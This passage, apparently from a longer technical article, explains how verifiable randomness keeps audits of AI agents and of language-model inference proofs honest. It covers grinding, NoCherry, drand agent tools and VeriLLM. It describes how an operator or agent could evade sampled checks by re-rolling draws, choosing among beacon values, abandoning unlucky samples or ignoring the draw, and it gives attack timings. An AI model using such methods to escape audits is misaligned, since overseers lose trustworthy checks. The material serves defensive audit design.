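Other services had weaknesses of this kind. With Pyth's service, the customer contributed a secret number and learned the result before it became public, so the customer could abandon the request if they disliked the result. Algorand's beacon stored its values for only a limited time. If a customer's program used the next value whenever the intended one was missing, a user could wait until the intended value expired to get another draw. Gorman and colleagues reported this to Algorand, whose team responded to resolve it. In both cases the random numbers were sound, but the rules for handling failures allowed a re-roll.

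### Why the decision identifier has to come first

A beacon publishes one value per round for everybody. To get a separate draw for each decision, a host can hash the beacon value together with the decision's identifier and turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the buyer can choose the identifier after the beacon value appears, it can try different ones until one gives an audit, just as an agent that knows the host's seed could. This attack, called grinding, would need only about a million hashes even for a one-in-a-million event, which takes a laptop a second or so.

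The operator therefore has to register the identifier, the mapping rule and the number of a future beacon round before that round takes place. It has to name the round because an operator that can choose among past rounds can grind as easily by changing the round as by changing the identifier. It must also register only one identifier per decision. Otherwise it could register twenty in advance and later show only the one that gave the result it wanted.

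In *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026), Lim and Yong measured how easy grinding is in an AI system. Their protocol lets a company prove that it ran a language model correctly without proving every step. The company divides the computation into chunks, commits to the values that pass between them, and then has to prove a random sample of the chunks, plus the first and last. In the simplest version, a hash of the company's own commitments determines the sample. A cheater can then falsify a value, check which chunks it would have to prove, and, if the sample includes a bad chunk, change the false value slightly to get a new sample.

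In the test on GPT-2, a small model, the false value spoiled 2 of the 25 chunks open to sampling. A 10-chunk sample would catch a cheater with one attempt 65% of the time. Over 200 trials, a cheater who used grinding needed 3 attempts on average, and at most 16, to find a sample that avoided both bad chunks. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so the average attack took under 0.05 seconds. When the sample depended on a value that arrived after the commitments, the cheater had only one attempt and escaped in 34% of 2,000 simulated challenges, close to the expected 35%.

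A late challenge works only if the company can't get another one. Lim and Yong require the auditor to assign an identifier to each request, and a trusted service to record exactly one set of commitments for that request before the challenge appears. Retries must keep the original identifier. The software accepts an outside challenge, but whoever deploys it must supply the registration service, the beacon and any penalty for refusing to answer. The system is a prototype, and most of its measurements used the simple version that a cheater can grind.

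### NoCherry

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) deals with the registration problem in more detail. Its protocol, NoCherry, is for someone who wants to show that a dataset is sound while keeping it private. For example, the maintainer of an AI benchmark can't publish the questions because developers might train models on them. The maintainer can reveal a random sample, but outsiders need to know that the maintainer didn't just pick the best questions.

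1. The maintainer hashes each question with its own random nonce and signs the list of hashes. The list also names the current drand round, say round 1,000.
2. It sends the list to several servers that independent organisations run. Each server accepts the list only if round 1,002 is still more than a second away.
3. When drand publishes round 1,002, everyone computes the sample from the new value and the hash of the list.
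4. The maintainer reveals the selected questions and their nonces. Any selected question that it fails to reveal counts against it.

NoCherry uses a drand network with a new round every three seconds, so the maintainer has two to five seconds to reach all the servers. The signed list names the round so that every server uses the same one. When three test servers each used the next round after the list arrived, small delays made them choose different rounds, and so nearly always different samples. With a named round, the servers' rounds matched for all 807 accepted submissions. Late submissions fail instead of moving to another round, because otherwise a cheater could be late on purpose.

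Karamuk and colleagues also calculate how much hidden repeats would help a maintainer. If 10 of 1,000 questions are bad and the sample contains 100, a single draw has a 35% chance of revealing none of the bad ones. With five secret draws, the chance of getting at least one such sample rises to 88%. Penalties can't easily offset this advantage. With one bad question and a 10% sample, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter a single attempt, but deterring five attempts would take a penalty of 99,999 times the gain.

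NoCherry fixes a name for each audit in advance. An honest server registers only one list under each name, and the auditor demands a receipt from every server on an agreed set, so one honest server is enough to block a second list. After the beacon round, the auditor also asks the servers what the maintainer registered. If the maintainer has abandoned a list because of an unlucky sample, the audit fails. However, a genuine fault at one server can also cause an honest maintainer to fail. A maintainer that can switch to another name or signing key can still evade the rule, so the auditor has to know who controls each key.

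The approach dates back to at least 2004, when RFC 3797, an internet standards document, described how to select a committee from a published list of volunteers using public random values generated after the list is published. Kroll and colleagues discussed the danger of re-drawing in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article on automated decisions, and proposed taking the seed from a beacon. NoCherry adds independent servers and receipts that anyone can check later without contacting those servers. Its current version hasn't been used in production, and the tests ran on local servers connected to the live beacon.

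The same steps would suit an agent. The operator would register each decision's identifier and mapping rule instead of questions, and a later beacon round would supply the draw. Just as NoCherry can't show that a dataset is complete, these steps couldn't show that every decision was registered, so the auditor would still need a separate list of the decisions that were due.

### Tools and proposals for AI agents

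Developers can already connect an agent to drand with *drand-mcp-server*, a free program listed in Glama's directory of agent tools. Its three functions return the latest value, the value at a given time and the value of a given round. Suggested uses include repeatable sampling and paying out rewards.

The program gives the agent a number that anyone can verify, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing among numbers. An agent can request the latest value every three seconds and see 20 values in a minute. If each value has a 0.3 probability of selecting a given action, the chance that at least one of them selects it is 99.9%. With the function for past rounds, the agent doesn't have to wait. The host should therefore publish the identifier, rule and round number in advance and fetch that round itself.

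The client should also count rounds by its own clock. In the NoCherry tests, a public relay's "latest" value was often several seconds old, and servers rejected 30% of the submissions that relied on it. When the client also used its own clock, servers rejected only 3%.

Choosing items from a list was still a planned feature when the program was listed, so the agent has to apply the mapping rule. Glama also lists related servers that offer scheduled draws and commit-then-reveal. A scheduled draw fits the problem better because it sets the draw time before the number exists.

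In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) build and test a system that uses verifiable random functions to check language models run on strangers' computers. A scheduler applies such a function to the hash of each request to decide which computer does the work and which ones check it. After the checkers have committed to their results, a second draw selects a few values for them to reveal, and a checker whose values are wrong loses a deposit. Because this draw comes after the commitment, a checker can't prepare only the values it will have to show. The first draw looks weaker. The published formula uses only the request and the scheduler's own records, so a scheduler that could write requests itself might try different wordings until the function picked a particular computer. Adding a beacon value published after the request, as Chainlink does with its block hash, would prevent that.

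### Keeping the draw secret until the agent has acted

The supplier gains nothing from learning early that an audit is coming, because it has already sent its invoices. But if the patrol agent with four servers makes its identifier, rule and beacon round public so that anyone can verify the draw immediately, the attacker can compute the agent's choice of server as soon as the agent can, and use it to plan an attack.

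The operator can avoid this by mixing a secret into the draw and revealing it only after the action:

1. Before the beacon round, the operator publishes a commitment to a long random secret and to the mapping rule, along with the decision's identifier and the round number.
2. When the beacon value appears, the host hashes it with the secret and the identifier to get the draw.
3. The agent inspects the server that the rule selects.
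4. The operator reveals the secret and the rule, and anyone can check the draw and the choice of server.

The operator can't rig this draw because it fixed the secret before it could know the beacon value, and the attacker can't predict the result without the secret. It may also be important to hide the rule, since an attacker who saw unequal probabilities could infer which server holds the most valuable data.

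The operator can still refuse to reveal its secret. Refusing can't get it a new draw, because all the inputs are fixed, but it could hide an override. Auditors should treat a missing reveal as a violation. The operator also needs a new secret for each decision. Otherwise, after the first reveal, anyone could compute each later draw as soon as its beacon value appeared. With a verifiable random function, the operator can keep one key and publish a separate output and proof after each inspection. An outside service that makes the draw would normally know the result before the agent acts, but Gorman and colleagues mention a design, FlexiRand, in which the service doesn't learn the output.

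Checking after the fact is enough for the inspector who commits to a 10% inspection rate, because each reveal lets the other side confirm that the previous day's decision followed the draw.

### What each design proves

None of these sources of randomness controls what an agent does with its number. An operator could commit to a seed, combine it with a drand value and publish a valid proof of the draw while its agent ignored the result. To check whether the agent followed the draw, an auditor needs a rule, committed to by the operator before the draw, that maps each possible result to one action. The auditor can then compare the action the rule requires with the one the agent took. Alternatively, the host can apply the rule and take the action itself, so the agent has no chance to disobey at that step. In both cases, proof that the action was carried out still has to come from the affected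 system.

| Design | Honest source | No selection among draws | Obedience | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator commits to its own seed | No, it may have tried many seeds first | Only after the commitment, with fixed identifiers | No | No |
| Two sides combine numbers by commit-then-reveal | Yes, if one side picks at random | Only if quitting never pays | No | No |
| Two sides combine numbers with a delay function | Yes, if one side picks at random | Yes, if nobody can finish the computation before the deadline | No | No |
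| drand round named in advance | Yes, if too few nodes collude to produce a signature | Yes, with one registered identifier per decision | No | No |
| NIST beacon round named in advance | Only if NIST is honest | Yes, with one registered identifier per decision | No | No |
| Verifiable random function with a registered key | Yes, if the input includes a value the key holder can't choose or predict | Yes, if requests and answers are on public record | No | No |
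| Any of these plus a committed mapping rule | Same as without the rule | Same as without the rule | Yes, if the action matches the rule | Only with a record from the affected system |
| Any of these plus a host that applies the rule and acts | Same as without the host | Same as without the host | Yes, if auditors can verify the host's code | Only with a record from the affected system |
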